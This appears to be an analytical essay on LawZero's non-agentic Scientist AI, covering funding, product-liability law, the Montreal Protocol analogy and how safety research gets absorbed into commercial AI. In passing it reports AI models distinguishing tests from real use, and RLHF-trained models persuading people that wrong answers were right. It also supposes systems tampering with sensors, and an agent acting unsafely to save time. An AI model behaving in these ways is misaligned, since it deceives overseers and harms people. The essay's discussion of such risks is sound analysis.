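ARIA now funds teams that use AI to write security-critical software and prove mathematically that it has the intended security properties. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each finished system. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives November 30, 2026 as the date for telling the latest applicants whether they succeeded.

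The stated aim has changed too. In November 2025 ARIA still referred on its *Safeguarded AI* page to "the safety standards we need for transformational AI". By December 2026 it wanted to show that fleets of AI agents could model and verify critical systems. The programme now relies on agents far more than its founders planned, but this is not a case of absorption, because the programme still has a safety purpose. Verified software is harder for criminals or rogue AI systems to break into.

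The ARIA case is some evidence of how quickly general AI can overtake a specialized programme, since less than 16 months passed between the call for demonstration teams and Dalrymple's explanation. We can't conclude much from it about whether practical success persuades people, because ARIA stopped before any team could achieve the success it had in mind.

Dalrymple cancelled the machine-learning work because he expected ordinary models to acquire the missing abilities, and a scientific project at LawZero could be cancelled for the same reason. If ordinary models caught up in science, a funder who shares Bengio's fear that ordinary training produces hidden goals would still have a reason to support Scientist AI, but a funder who wanted only the science would not.

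### Where a non-agentic group would stand

A non-agentic group could compete on roughly equal terms for datasets, compute and prizes, as long as officials judge the results and not the method. It would be at a disadvantage in programmes designed for AI that runs experiments with little human involvement. LawZero could still offer the Genesis Mission a predictor for agents to consult, but it would then earn its funding by helping agents do more.

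An advantage is most likely where mistakes have serious consequences and users need to understand a prediction before they act on it. Ammann lists scientific modelling, such as climate and epidemiology models, among ARIA's possible future applications. She writes that the goal is "not certified autonomy" but models that people can audit and use for important decisions. This matches Scientist AI's intended strengths quite well. But ARIA has put cybersecurity first, has not decided whether to open another call for applications in 2027, and plans to end the programme that year.

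The grants may also be too small to add much to LawZero's income. An average first-phase grant from ARIA was worth about C$1 million (at about C$1.85 to the pound), about 1/300 of the maximum that Canada and Germany have promised LawZero. Public science programmes could be more valuable to LawZero as a source of data and of partners, such as hospitals or grid operators, that could test its predictions on real decisions.

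## Could a working non-agentic system change the rules for AI agents?

A government that restricts AI agents gives up whatever benefits those agents would have brought. If a non-agentic system could provide many of the same benefits, the restriction would sacrifice fewer of them, and lawmakers would have less reason to resist it. This matters to LawZero because a grant funds only LawZero's own work, while a law would also bind companies with no interest in its methods.

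### Who makes the argument

In *AI Scientists*, an essay from before LawZero existed, Bengio argued that if an AI can bring benefits without acting by itself in the world, people can enjoy those benefits without first solving the alignment problem. This suggested a ban on powerful autonomous systems unless someone proved them safe.

By April 2026 he was putting more weight on showing that the alternative works. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, he said governments are unwilling to regulate because they expect AI to bring growth and fear that safety rules would help rival countries. He argued that a "demonstrably safe way of building competent AIs" would make regulation much easier, though still necessary because some companies would choose the dangerous method anyway.

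Advocates of "tool AI" make a broader version of the argument. They want AI that solves particular problems and stays under human control. This can include narrow systems with some autonomy. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told a conference in Lisbon that tool AI could create an inspiring future without artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, and better. He called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024).

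The Future of Life Institute released a Statement on Superintelligence on October 22, 2025, and almost 65,000 people signed it that month, according to the institute's newsletter. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, quotes several signatories who argue that tools can substitute for superintelligence. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and said controllable tools could deliver AI's benefits more reliably. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, wanted rapid development of tools that help cure diseases. These signatories offered no evidence that tools can do as much good, and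 a successful non-agentic system would provide some.

The statement fits Scientist AI less well than these quotations suggest, because it covers any AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, whether or not the AI is an agent. A Scientist AI capable enough to guard the most advanced agents might therefore be prohibited too. Good evidence that it was safe could then help create the scientific consensus that would end the prohibition.

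### How much would the substitute have to replace?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A working non-agentic substitute for AI agents would ease the dilemma, because a mistaken restriction on agents would do less harm.

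Suppose AI agents would bring a country benefits worth 100 and expected harm worth 50. Banning them would not be worthwhile, because the country would lose 100 to avoid 50. If a harmless non-agentic system could supply 70 of the 100, the country would lose only 30 by banning agents, and the ban would be worthwhile. In this example, a substitute changes the decision only if it supplies more than half of the agents' benefits.

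Lawmakers will disagree about all these numbers, and some already think the expected harm exceeds the benefits. The public may not need a substitute either. In the Future of Life Institute's own poll, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Governments worried about rivals are harder to satisfy, because they need a substitute that would make their country roughly as strong as agents would.

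### Reasonable alternative design

American product liability law already contains a version of the substitute argument. People who sue over a dangerous design often have to show that the manufacturer could have chosen a safer one. The best-known statement of this test is section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, adopted in 1997. Under this section, a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe. *Alternative Approaches To Alternative Design* calls this requirement the Restatement's most notable and controversial feature.

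Each state decides whether to follow the Restatement, since it is not a statute. Henderson and Twerski, who helped draft its alternative-design requirement, defend it in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design* as the majority position in American courts. Clune (2024) prefers the consumer-expectations test, under which a product must be as safe as consumers expect, and objects that the Restatement lets judges end cases before a jury can weigh the evidence. A working non-agentic system would matter most in states that require an alternative design, since elsewhere a victim might win without showing one.

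Under the Restatement's official comments, a plaintiff does not have to build a prototype. An expert can testify that the alternative was practical when the manufacturer sold the product. A working system would still help the plaintiff, because the developer of an agent could otherwise dismiss non-agentic AI as speculation. But a system that first works in 2028 would not help people harmed by an agent sold in 2027.

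### An accident in a drug-screening laboratory

Suppose a laboratory buys an agent to screen compounds for a new drug. The agent chooses the compounds, directs robots to mix and test them, and uses the results to plan the next round. One night it combines two reagents to save time, and the fumes injure a technician, who sues the agent's developer.

The technician's lawyers might propose, as the alternative design, a predictive model that ranks the compounds and leaves a scientist to approve each experiment. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that passive systems do less harm because a person has to interpret the output and act on it. In this case, a chemist reviewing the experiment would probably have noticed the dangerous mixture.

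The developer would reply that a model that ranks compounds does a different job from an agent that runs a laboratory. This difference matters because, under jury instructions from the New Jersey Courts, a manufacturer wins the case if it proves that no feasible alternative would have prevented the harm "without substantially impairing" the product's intended function. The agent's function is to work unattended, and in the earlier example human approval cut a robotic laboratory's output from 84 experiments a week to 25. A court could easily call that 70% loss a substantial impairment.

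A better alternative would be the same agent with a guardrail. The laboratory would keep its unattended robots, but the guardrail would block the dangerous instruction. LawZero's research director, Iulian Serban, calls Scientist AI the "ideal solution" for monitoring advanced AI systems in this way. However, Bengio accepted in the April interview that a monitor as capable as the agent would roughly double the compute cost.

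Some invented figures show how a court might compare the two designs. If the agent has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that costs US$1 million, the expected harm is US$20,000 a year. A guardrail that prevents 80% of such accidents saves US$16,000 a year, so it looks reasonable if extra compute and false alarms cost US$10,000 a year, but not if they cost US$30,000. The predictive model might save the full US$20,000, but the laboratory would lose about 3,070 experiments a year, worth about US$153,000 even at US$50 each.

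The lawyers, like a buyer of guardrails, would need tests of the guardrail itself, so a record-breaking protein model would be almost irrelevant to this case.

The Restatement gives plaintiffs one way to win without showing a safer alternative design. Its comments discuss a toy gun that fires hard pellets. Soft pellets would be safer, but a court might decide that buyers want the realism of hard ones, so a soft-pellet gun would not be a true alternative. The court could still find the design manifestly unreasonable because the toy is dangerous and has little social value. This argument would probably fail against an AI agent that speeds up drug research, because the agent has much more social value than a toy.

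### What current bills and the EU directive would accept

Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product under American law. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill by senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would settle this for AI and would accept the substitute argument almost as the Restatement does. A person who claims that an AI system has a defective design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the risk. The bill would waive this requirement if the design is "manifestly unreasonable", but Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that it does not expressly define the term.

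The bill's definition of design is unusually helpful to LawZero. It includes the choice of training data, the training itself and any unexpected skills or behaviour in the system. A claimant could therefore argue that a different way of training was the safer alternative. Bengio says Scientist AI differs from ordinary models only in its training objective and its treatment of the data, and both would fall within this definition.

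Other parts of the bill are less favourable or less clear. It covers software that makes predictions as well as software that takes actions, so LawZero would face the same liability as the developer of an agent. The bill also makes developers liable for unreasonably dangerous products even if they took every possible care. Its section on alternative designs refers to a different provision, which covers failures to take reasonable care, so courts would have to decide whether these stricter claims also require an alternative design.

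Some tool-AI advocates propose explicitly favoring non-agentic systems through strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous. Developers of systems that lack one of these properties would face only the usual fault-based liability. A developer could then reduce its legal risk by removing autonomy, and no claimant would have to prove that the non-autonomous system did the same job.

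The AI LEAD Act is unlikely to become law in its present form. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page lists it as introduced, the first stage, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. A competing bill, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals use their AI, if the developers publish certain information about it. Under those terms, a claimant would gain much less from showing that a safer alternative existed.

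The European Union's revised product liability directive expressly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A claimant could use a working non-agentic system as evidence of what people may reasonably expect. But under the directive, a product is not defective solely because a better one is available, so the comparison could support a claim but would not be enough on its own.

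The directive covers a narrower range of losses than the AI LEAD Act. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses, which the American bill counts as harm. Riedl and Desai mention a loss of this kind, in which a shopping agent bought a dozen eggs for US$31.43.

### Standards set by the best performers

Liability applies after the harm, and a rich company may prefer to pay for accidents rather than prevent them. Lawmakers could instead set limits in advance. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes legal ceilings on how much agency developers may build into their systems, and compares them to emission standards. American air-pollution law offers a method for choosing those ceilings.

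Section 112 of the Clean Air Act deals with toxic pollutants such as mercury and benzene. Until 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to decide what level of each pollutant would protect public health. This led to long disputes, and in 20 years the agency regulated only seven pollutants. Congress then told it to start from what factories had already achieved. In an industry with at least 30 plants, the limit for existing plants must be at least as strict as the average of the cleanest 12%. A new plant must at least match the best-controlled similar plant. The EPA can consider cost when deciding whether to set stricter limits, but it can't use cost to weaken these minimums.

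AI law has no close equivalent. If it did, a regulator might count the unauthorized actions of 50 laboratory agents and find that the best six average two per 10,000 tasks. Every existing agent would have to do at least that well. If the best agent took only one such action per 20,000 tasks, every new agent would have to match it. One working system could raise the standard for a whole industry without lawmakers having to agree on how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable.

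Much would depend on whether a predictor counts as "similar" to an agent. A pure predictor takes no unauthorized actions because it takes no actions at all, so developers of agents would call the comparison meaningless. The Supreme Court considered a related problem in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), under another section of the same Act. The EPA had based limits for coal plants partly on the assumption that power companies would switch to gas, wind and solar. The Court ruled that Congress had not clearly given the agency the power to set limits that way. By analogy, an AI regulator could probably require agents to carry a proven guardrail, but would need explicit authority to make companies replace agents with predictors.

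Violations by AI agents would also be harder to measure than pollution from a chimney. An instrument in the chimney records what comes out, and the chimney cannot behave differently during an inspection. But the International AI Safety Report finds that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A low count of minor violations would also reveal little about the risk of rare disasters.

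### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

The most encouraging precedent for the substitute argument is the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were cheap and stable, in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and this ban was easy because manufacturers could already use other propellants or simple pumps.

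In refrigeration, by contrast, the new chemicals that could replace CFCs would cost several times as much, so few customers would have bought them without a rule limiting CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, looked for substitutes in the 1970s but stopped at the start of the 1980s, when further American rules began to seem unlikely. It resumed in 1986, as governments negotiated international limits, and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them.

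Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before CFC substitutes were in large-scale production. The treaty required industrialized countries to halve their CFC consumption by 1998. The economist Eugenie Dugoua later compared patents and scientific articles on the substitutes with those on similar chemicals, and found that work on the substitutes grew much faster after the treaty. As substitutes improved, governments tightened the rules. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 industrialized countries moved their deadline to 1996.

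This history suggests that lawmakers can act once a substitute is plausible, before it is finished. It also suggests that LawZero might gain more from the prospect of a rule than from a scientific prize. If governments announced that from 2030 every laboratory agent must have an independently tested guardrail, AI companies would have a commercial reason to pay for the research now. The evidence is imperfect because alarm over the Antarctic ozone hole, which scientists reported in 1985, probably influenced both DuPont and the negotiators.

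The comparison with CFCs also has limits. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, inspectors could measure production in tonnes, and the same companies could profit from selling the substitutes. AI agents are harder to count, because running a predictor in a loop can turn it into an agent. Keeping old refrigerators gave no country a military advantage, whereas a country that keeps its agents might gain one over a country that gives them up.

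The treaty restricted trade with non-members to discourage countries from staying out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Bengio's idea for an AI treaty has a similar element, with countries promising to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate others.

Some substitutes caused new problems. The hydrofluorocarbons that replaced CFCs in many refrigerators are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce them too. A non-agentic model could likewise remove one danger and leave another, such as deliberate misuse.

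### Does a predictor do the same job?

A laboratory that replaces its agent with a protein model loses the system that plans experiments, runs them and interprets the results, whereas a refrigerator with a new coolant still keeps food cold. If predicting which compounds will work takes 20% of a drug project's time, a perfect, instant predictor saves only that 20%, while an agent that does every stage twice as fast saves 50%. The predictor would provide less than half of the agent's benefit, and many laboratories would let their agent use the predictor.

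Regulators could respond by restricting agents only where a substitute works. The Montreal Protocol similarly allowed CFCs in asthma inhalers for years after the general deadline, while companies developed replacements. An AI rule might require human approval of each experiment in toxicity screening, for example, but not in other research. Such a rule would be easy to justify but would do little about the main danger. Bengio worries much less about agents with one narrow task than about general agents, which a narrow predictor can't replace.

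Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April, writes that until recently the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI was that people want agents. LawZero has changed its plans partly for this reason. Bengio now intends to follow the guardrail with an agent based on the same honest predictor. The agent would choose actions by estimating how likely each one is to achieve the user's goal safely. Bengio believes he can extend the mathematical safety argument to this design.

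If it worked, this agent would answer the same-job objection much better than any predictor could. Lawmakers would also have little reason to cap agency itself, and could instead require developers to train agents by a method with comparable evidence of safety. Companies that now say they cannot be both safe and competitive would lose that excuse.

LawZero cannot build a non-agentic system at full scale alone, since Wiblin puts the cost in the billions. Bengio's more modest aim is to compare small models of the same size and show that his training makes them more honest without making them less capable. That result would be more useful to a regulator than a discovery in biology, because it would be direct evidence about whether companies could follow a stricter rule.

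### Could success weaken the case for regulation?

If a non-agentic model produced a cure, opponents of regulation could cite it as a reason not to slow the AI industry, without mentioning how the model worked. Bengio says governments hesitate to regulate because they believe AI brings growth, and a spectacular medical result would strengthen that belief. Scientists and patients would also have a reason to oppose a rule that covered every AI system. The AI LEAD Act, which defines AI broadly, could meet such resistance from people who have never used an agent.

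A reliable guardrail might cause a different kind of complacency if ministers concluded that agents no longer need special limits. Bengio warns that someone could still remove the guardrail or use a well-behaved AI to seize power. Better training would not prevent this, and he now thinks a dictatorship that relies on AI is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control.

Benefits can also be an argument for rules. The Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page bill summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, cites possible advances in medicine and science and says that innovation and safety are compatible. The International AI Safety Report warns that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption. Most people, for example, value new drugs and still expect governments to test them before sale.

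Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether people know the benefit came from a system that could not act by itself, and whether the proposed rule exempts such systems. Researchers could test the first condition cheaply by telling one group of voters that AI had found a cure, telling another that an AI that could not act by itself had found it, and asking both whether they support limits on AI agents.

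## How can a scientific success lose its safety purpose?

If a non-agentic system found a cure but the public heard only that AI had found it, the result would lose part of its safety purpose. Even if nobody opposed that purpose, users, journalists, funders, new employees and competitors could each make reasonable decisions that together turned the work into ordinary AI for science.

### How absorption happens

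Suppose LawZero publishes a model that predicts which experimental drugs will damage the liver, and the model beats every existing tool. Drug companies adopt it because fewer of their trials fail. A toxicologist choosing between models compares their accuracy, speed and price. She has no reason to ask whether the developers avoided rewarding a model for the effects of its predictions, because a model with that safeguard would look the same in her daily work as one without it.

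Journalists then credit AI in general. They can explain the liver result in one sentence, but explaining consequence invariance takes several paragraphs, which most editors would cut.

After the result, a health foundation offers a restricted grant to extend the model to kidney damage, and a drug company offers to pay for predictions about its own compounds. LawZero accepts because both projects are useful and pay salaries. As in the earlier break-even example, the organization could then grow while its safety programme lost money. Deadlines make this worse, since a study of hidden goals can always be postponed to finish the kidney model a customer wants by March.

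As the organization grows, it hires chemists and toxicologists, and after a few years some of them lead teams. A director who wanted to move half the compute to guardrails would then be asking these people to give up their own work.

Meanwhile, other laboratories copy the method once LawZero publishes it, keeping the parts that improve accuracy and dropping those that only add cost. They might keep contextualization, because it could help a model cope with unreliable papers. They would probably drop consequence invariance, because companies normally keep the version of a model that customers like best.

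These steps can come in a different order, and a project can survive some of them. A case counts as absorption only if the work had a safety purpose before it spread and people dropped that purpose afterwards. Of the four cases below, Ought comes closest to meeting this definition.

### GFlowNets

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a neural network that builds objects piece by piece, such as a molecule from chemical fragments. Yoshua Bengio's group developed the method, and his son Emmanuel led the first paper. Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, wanted a system that would produce many different good candidates, because ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on one or a few. Their rule is that the chance of producing an object should be proportional to its reward:

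π(*x*) = *R*(*x*) ÷ *Z*

Here π(*x*) is the probability of producing the object *x*, *R*(*x*) is its reward (a positive score), and *Z* is the sum of the rewards of all possible objects. If only three molecules were possible, with rewards of 6, 3 and 1, a trained GFlowNet would produce them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A system that maximized the reward would always produce the first.

Nobody can score every possible molecule to calculate *Z*, so the method treats building a molecule like water running through pipes. Water enters at an empty starting point, divides at each choice of fragment, and leaves at the finished molecules in amounts equal to their scores. At every junction in between, inflow must equal outflow. The network estimates the flow through each pipe, and training reduces the mismatches. To build a molecule, the network picks each fragment with a probability proportional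 to the flow through its pipe.

Suppose the best molecule in the example can start with either of two fragments, P or Q, while the second-best must start with P and the worst with Q. One solution sends 7 units of water through P, 4 of which go on to the best molecule, and 3 units through Q, 2 of which do, so the best molecule receives 6 of the 10 units, as it should. A method that treated the two routes as leading to separate molecules would count the best one twice and produce it 75% of the time instead of 60%. With real molecules, this error grows quickly with size, because larger molecules can be built in far more orders.

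Variety is useful in drug discovery because the scores come from a cheap substitute for laboratory tests. If the score for one molecule is wrong and a chemist tests 100 near-copies of it, all 100 will probably fail.

In the paper's main experiment, the GFlowNet assembled molecules that might bind to a particular enzyme. A separate model, trained on 300,000 molecules, scored them, mostly between 0 and 10. Only 233 molecules in the model's training data scored above 8. In its best run, the GFlowNet found 2,339 that did, of which 39 were in the training data. It also found more than 1,500 distinct structural types above that score, while a rival method called MARS found fewer than 100. This showed that the search worked, but not that the molecules would make good drugs. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that real drug design must also consider toxicity and whether chemists can make the molecule.

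Researchers soon used GFlowNets elsewhere. *Pretraining Generative Flow Networks with Inexpensive Rewards for Molecular Graph Generation* (2025) lists uses in biological sequences, causal discovery and the scheduling of computations. In May 2023, the drug-discovery company Recursion announced that it would buy Valence Discovery, an AI chemistry start-up, and that Yoshua Bengio would continue to advise it. The purchase covered Valence's whole chemistry platform, so it doesn't show what GFlowNets alone were worth. In *Boltz-2* (2025), Passaro, Corso and colleagues from MIT, Valence and Recursion used a GFlowNet to design new molecules, with a reward based on their model's predictions of how tightly each molecule would bind to a protein.

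GFlowNets did not start with a safety purpose, so none of this removed one. The 2021 paper gives drug discovery as a motivating application and foresees no negative social impact. In an early blog post, *Generative Flow Networks*, Bengio wrote that he had rarely been so enthusiastic about a research direction. He cited reasoning, causality and generalization, and did not mention safety.

Bengio gave GFlowNets a safety purpose in May 2023, the month of the Valence announcement, when he proposed AI Scientists and cited GFlowNet research as a step towards them. His abstract for a talk that year, *GFlowNets for Bayesian Inference*, explains the connection. A GFlowNet's reward can be a theory's prior probability (how plausible it was before the evidence) multiplied by its likelihood (how probable it makes the evidence). If two theories were equally plausible beforehand but one makes the evidence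 three times as probable, the GFlowNet will propose that theory three times as often. With this reward, it samples from the Bayesian posterior, which Scientist AI is supposed to approximate.

The safety-relevant part of this plan is the choice of reward. The same GFlowNet algorithm can be used to describe the world, by proposing theories in proportion to their plausibility, or to find something its users want, by proposing molecules in proportion to their binding strength. A drug company can therefore use the whole algorithm without accepting any of Bengio's safety argument.

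Even Mila gave that argument little attention in *GFlowNets*, its article about a November 2023 workshop. The article is subtitled "AI at the service of scientific discovery". About 100 researchers attended the workshop, half of them from fields such as biology, physics and chemistry. The article mentions safety only in the sense that a system such as a self-driving car could show its user how uncertain it is about a direction.

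GFlowNets are therefore weak evidence for absorption but good evidence that a method can attract scientists without attracting them to a safety programme. Scientists can also move from drug discovery to safety work. Emmanuel Bengio worked at Valence and Recursion and is now a machine-learning scientist at LawZero, according to his Mila profile, *Emmanuel Bengio*. LawZero can now use several years of experience that drug-discovery companies paid for.

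### Ought and Elicit

Ought, a non-profit that worried about how developers supervise AI, distinguished two methods in *The spectrum* (2022). Developers can supervise outcomes, by rewarding whatever produces good final results, or supervise the process, by checking that each step makes sense. Supervising the process is similar to how engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope before launch because they understood its parts and how they would unfold.

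Ought's main example was a review of scientific literature. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system could clarify the question, search for papers, check whether each one studied similar people in a randomized trial, discard the weak ones and combine the rest. People can demonstrate and correct each of these small tasks without waiting years to see whether the supplements worked.

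Ought gave two reasons for preferring this method. First, it could make AI useful for long-term questions, such as the effects of a policy over decades, where developers have little outcome data to train on. Second, it would be safer, because an advanced system trained on outcomes might learn to produce good measurements deceptively, for example by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions.

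Ought built a literature tool called Elicit on these ideas, and its strategy resembled one LawZero might follow. Ought wrote that impressive results from process supervision might shift researchers' preferences towards such systems. It also predicted strong pressure against them, because a developer can nearly always improve a chosen score by training the whole system on it, though this sacrifices steps that people can understand.

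In September 2023 Ought (2023) turned Elicit into a separate public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social mission that can take investors' money. Ought sold its intellectual property to the company in exchange for a stake, and most of its staff moved there. Elicit had raised US$9 million. Ought expected to do very little for the next few years, although it might resume work if Elicit made a profit.

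The tool then spread quickly. In February 2025 Elicit announced that it had raised another US$22 million at a valuation of US$100 million, and said that more than 400,000 researchers used the tool every month. Elicit says that by April 2026 its staff had held more than 500 conversations with leading drug companies and outside advisers. It now promotes the product partly by its accuracy, including a 95% success rate at finding the relevant studies for 994 medical reviews. Drug companies need such figures, but the figures measure outcomes.

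Elicit has also become more like an agent. Mohanty and Annamalai (2026) recall in *AI-powered research is now multiplayer* that the company started by helping people automate evidence synthesis and later added a Research Agent. In *Introducing Routines*, Annamalai (September 2026) describes a feature that runs this agent on a daily or weekly schedule. For example, the agent could search for new evidence on a cancer therapy every Monday, judge what matters, update a summary and report the changes. This shift suggests that paying customers want more agent-like tools, though it does not break a promise, because Ought never opposed agents as such.

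Some of the safety purpose remains. In an undated statement on its website, Elicit still says it builds its product with process supervision and wants to warn companies about "the dangers of excessive outcome focus". Its users can follow links to the sources and check the agent's work. But the independent non-profit that could study process supervision when no customer needed it is mostly gone.

Elicit's success does not seem to have changed how the largest laboratories train their models. Since late 2024 these laboratories have relied heavily on reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers in mathematics and programming. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had also tried rewarding individual steps for its R1 model, but had found this hard to scale. Of the four cases, Ought is the closest to LawZero's situation. It was a safety non-profit that produced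 a useful scientific tool and attracted money and users, but the wider field still moved towards rewarding final answers. It is a case of partial absorption, because the company kept the idea but most of the safety research stopped.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and one of the three directors who approved the sale, had already seen another of his ideas become a commercial success.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

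In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on goals that people can recognize but cannot easily write down. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the system to score well on the reward model. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

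The reward model usually rests on a simple formula:

chance that a person prefers A to B = e^*r*(A) ÷ (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

Here *r* is the reward model's score for each answer. Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen over the other, and an answer that scores one point higher has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these percentages match people's choices as closely as possible.

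The method, known as RLHF, was partly a response to the safety problem that a system can satisfy a badly written goal in a way nobody wanted. Human feedback seemed a better guide than a formula, and Christiano hoped to build on it later with methods for supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to judge.

The commercial value of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became clear in 2022. OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a language model trained with RLHF to answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large but had not been trained this way. ChatGPT followed that November, and RLHF became a standard part of training chatbots. Users valued a program that followed instructions, and few knew or cared that the method came partly from research on controlling advanced AI.

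Researchers still disagree about whether RLHF improved safety. Christiano defended it in a 2023 essay, arguing that it had done little to speed up AI progress because imitating good examples worked nearly as well and companies would have developed RLHF anyway. He also argued that without it, people would have underestimated what language models could do, and a more sudden jump might have come later. RLHF had direct benefits too. OpenAI's 2022 model, which was trained with it, gave true answers more often than GPT-3, and companies still use human feedback to teach models to refuse dangerous requests.

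Critics reply that RLHF made models more profitable without making them trustworthy. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested the second point in 2024 by giving people a few minutes to judge a model's answers. After RLHF, the model was no better at the question-answering and programming tasks, but it was better at convincing people it was right. On the question-answering task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points.

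LawZero sides with the critics. In the 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues say that RLHF amplifies the problem of hidden goals. If they are right, a method from safety research became one of the dangers that LawZero was later founded to avoid.

RLHF only partly fits the claim about absorption. The method spread much further than the concern behind it, and the plan to supervise systems more capable than people received far less attention than the chatbots. But the companies did not drop safety altogether, and the method gave their alignment researchers a role in making products. Because RLHF was a general training method rather than a result in one scientific field, it is better evidence about copying than about restricted grants or new biologists.

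Copying could affect LawZero similarly. If LawZero released its estimator, a company could apply RLHF to it until customers liked the answers better. The product might still be called Scientist AI, but its training would now reward pleasing people, which consequence invariance is meant to prevent.

### Drexler's nanotechnology

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler popularized the word "nanotechnology" for his plan to build almost anything with atomic precision. Molecular machines called assemblers would put reactive molecules exactly where they were needed. Drexler warned that assemblers that could copy themselves might spread out of control and destroy living things, a danger he called "gray goo", and that the first government to have them might use them as weapons. The same year, he co-founded the Foresight Institute to help society prepare.

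In 2000, President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which received over US$450 million of public money in its first full year and has since received tens of billions. But the initiative defined nanotechnology by size, as work on structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. This definition covered much existing chemistry, physics and materials science, such as new coatings, carbon nanotubes and smaller electronic components, and very little of the money went to assemblers.

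The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, was a leading supporter of the initiative and Drexler's best-known critic. He argued that an assembler's fingers would be too thick to handle single atoms in so small a space, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins. In their published debate in 2003, Smalley also accused Drexler and his supporters of frightening children with stories about self-replicating robots.

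Congress passed a nanotechnology law the same year. An earlier version of the bill provided for a study of molecular manufacturing, Drexler's term for his plan, but the final law provided for one on "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published its review in 2006. The council found that nobody could yet reliably predict what systems like Drexler's would achieve, and recommended experiments to find out.

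The word "nanotechnology" spread, along with some of the excitement Drexler had created. The programme dropped his goal of atomically precise manufacturing, and most of the audience for his warnings stopped listening. Some concern for safety survived, since the law also called for a study of responsible development that covered self-replicating machines, and the initiative paid for research on whether tiny particles are toxic. If Smalley was right about the chemistry, neglecting assemblers did little harm.

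Drexler's case is a poor example of a scientific success losing its safety purpose, because he had designs and calculations but no working assembler. The materials researchers had their own results and did not need his work. If anything, the case supports pursuing results, since officials might have found it harder to leave Drexler out if he had demonstrated a simple machine.

It also shows that a safety concern can drive funders away. Materials scientists feared that talk of gray goo would turn the public against their field, so they had a reason to distance themselves from Drexler. A health foundation that admired LawZero's liver model might likewise prefer its press release not to mention human extinction.

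### Narrow models inside agents

Absorption can deprive a safety programme of credit and money, and the result may also help make agents more capable. The most sophisticated research platforms already use specialized models, and IFP names Periodic Labs and Radical AI among the start-ups that aim to connect AI agents to automated laboratories.

A better predictor helps both people and agents, but it can help agents more. In the earlier example, a robotic laboratory ran 84 experiments a week without human approval and 25 with it. If 1% of experiments find a promising compound, the laboratory finds 0.84 a week without approval and 0.25 with it. A non-agentic model that triples the success rate would raise these figures to 2.52 and 0.75. The laboratory would find more compounds either way, but the advantage of removing human approval would grow from about 0.6 compounds a week to almost 1.8.

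Developers can also use a predictor that has no goals to train a system that pursues one. Boltz-2, for example, only estimates how strongly molecules bind, using at least 1,000 times less computation than the most accurate physical simulations. Passaro and colleagues describe a workflow in which a GFlowNet proposes molecules, Boltz-2 scores them, and the GFlowNet learns to propose more that score well. They call the GFlowNet a "generative agent", but it has a single narrow task, so it is not the kind of agent Bengio fears most.

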